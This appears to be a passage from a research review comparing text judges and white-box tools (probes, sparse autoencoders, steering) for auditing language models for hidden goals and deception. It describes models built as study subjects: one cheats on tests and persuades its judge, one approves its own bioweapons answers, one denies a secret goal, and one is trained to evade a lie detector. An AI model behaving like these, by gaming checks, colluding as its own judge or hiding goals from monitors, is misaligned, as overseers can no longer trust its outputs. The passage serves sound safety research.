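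The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. This tool required no access to activations.

The white-box tools included activation oracles, steering, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. Their effect depended on how the audited model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

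Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The modest black-to-white boosts that Parrack and colleagues measured may have a similar cause.

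The result is consistent with the successes of trained probes, because none of these tools had labelled examples of the behaviour the agent was looking for. But a probe's high AUROC at detecting a known behaviour doesn't show that access to activations will help someone who doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for.

### The case for looking inside anyway

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, the organisation behind FIBS, argues for white-box methods partly because good text judges are hard to find. A judge may be too weak to supervise an advanced model or, if it is strong enough, may not be trustworthy. The team built a model that judged safety accurately on nearly all inputs but always approved its own answers about bioweapons. Another model wrote code that passed only the given test and used a dubious justification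 to persuade a small judge to accept it. A linear probe can't collude or be persuaded by an argument because it has no goals.

The competition weakens part of this argument. A judge with 9 billion parameters did well at judging models with up to 120 billion, and the organisers' probes did much worse. But the argument about weak judges concerns harder cases. Most of the lies in the development data were simple factual claims, and the suspects weren't trying to persuade the judge.

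FAR.AI's other main argument is that a model with a secret goal may leave no evidence in its output. Its example is a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. A judge can't detect the goal from the denial alone, just as in the pairs of identical denials, but someone who reads twenty physics answers could notice the word. A goal that affects behaviour leaves evidence across conversations, and in *AuditBench* the agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery just by chatting. Activations are more clearly needed when the goal hasn't yet affected any output that the judge can read.

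The team says probes may generalise less well than judges, which start with broad knowledge of the world. The transfer tests support that concern. They also suggest that more varied training data can help, though no single dataset is yet free of accidental features.

Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in a model trained to evade an internal readout. FAR.AI's team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to weaken text monitors more than probes, because it puts more pressure on outputs than on activations. That would favour probes in the long run, but only those that already work on the kinds of deception they are meant to catch.
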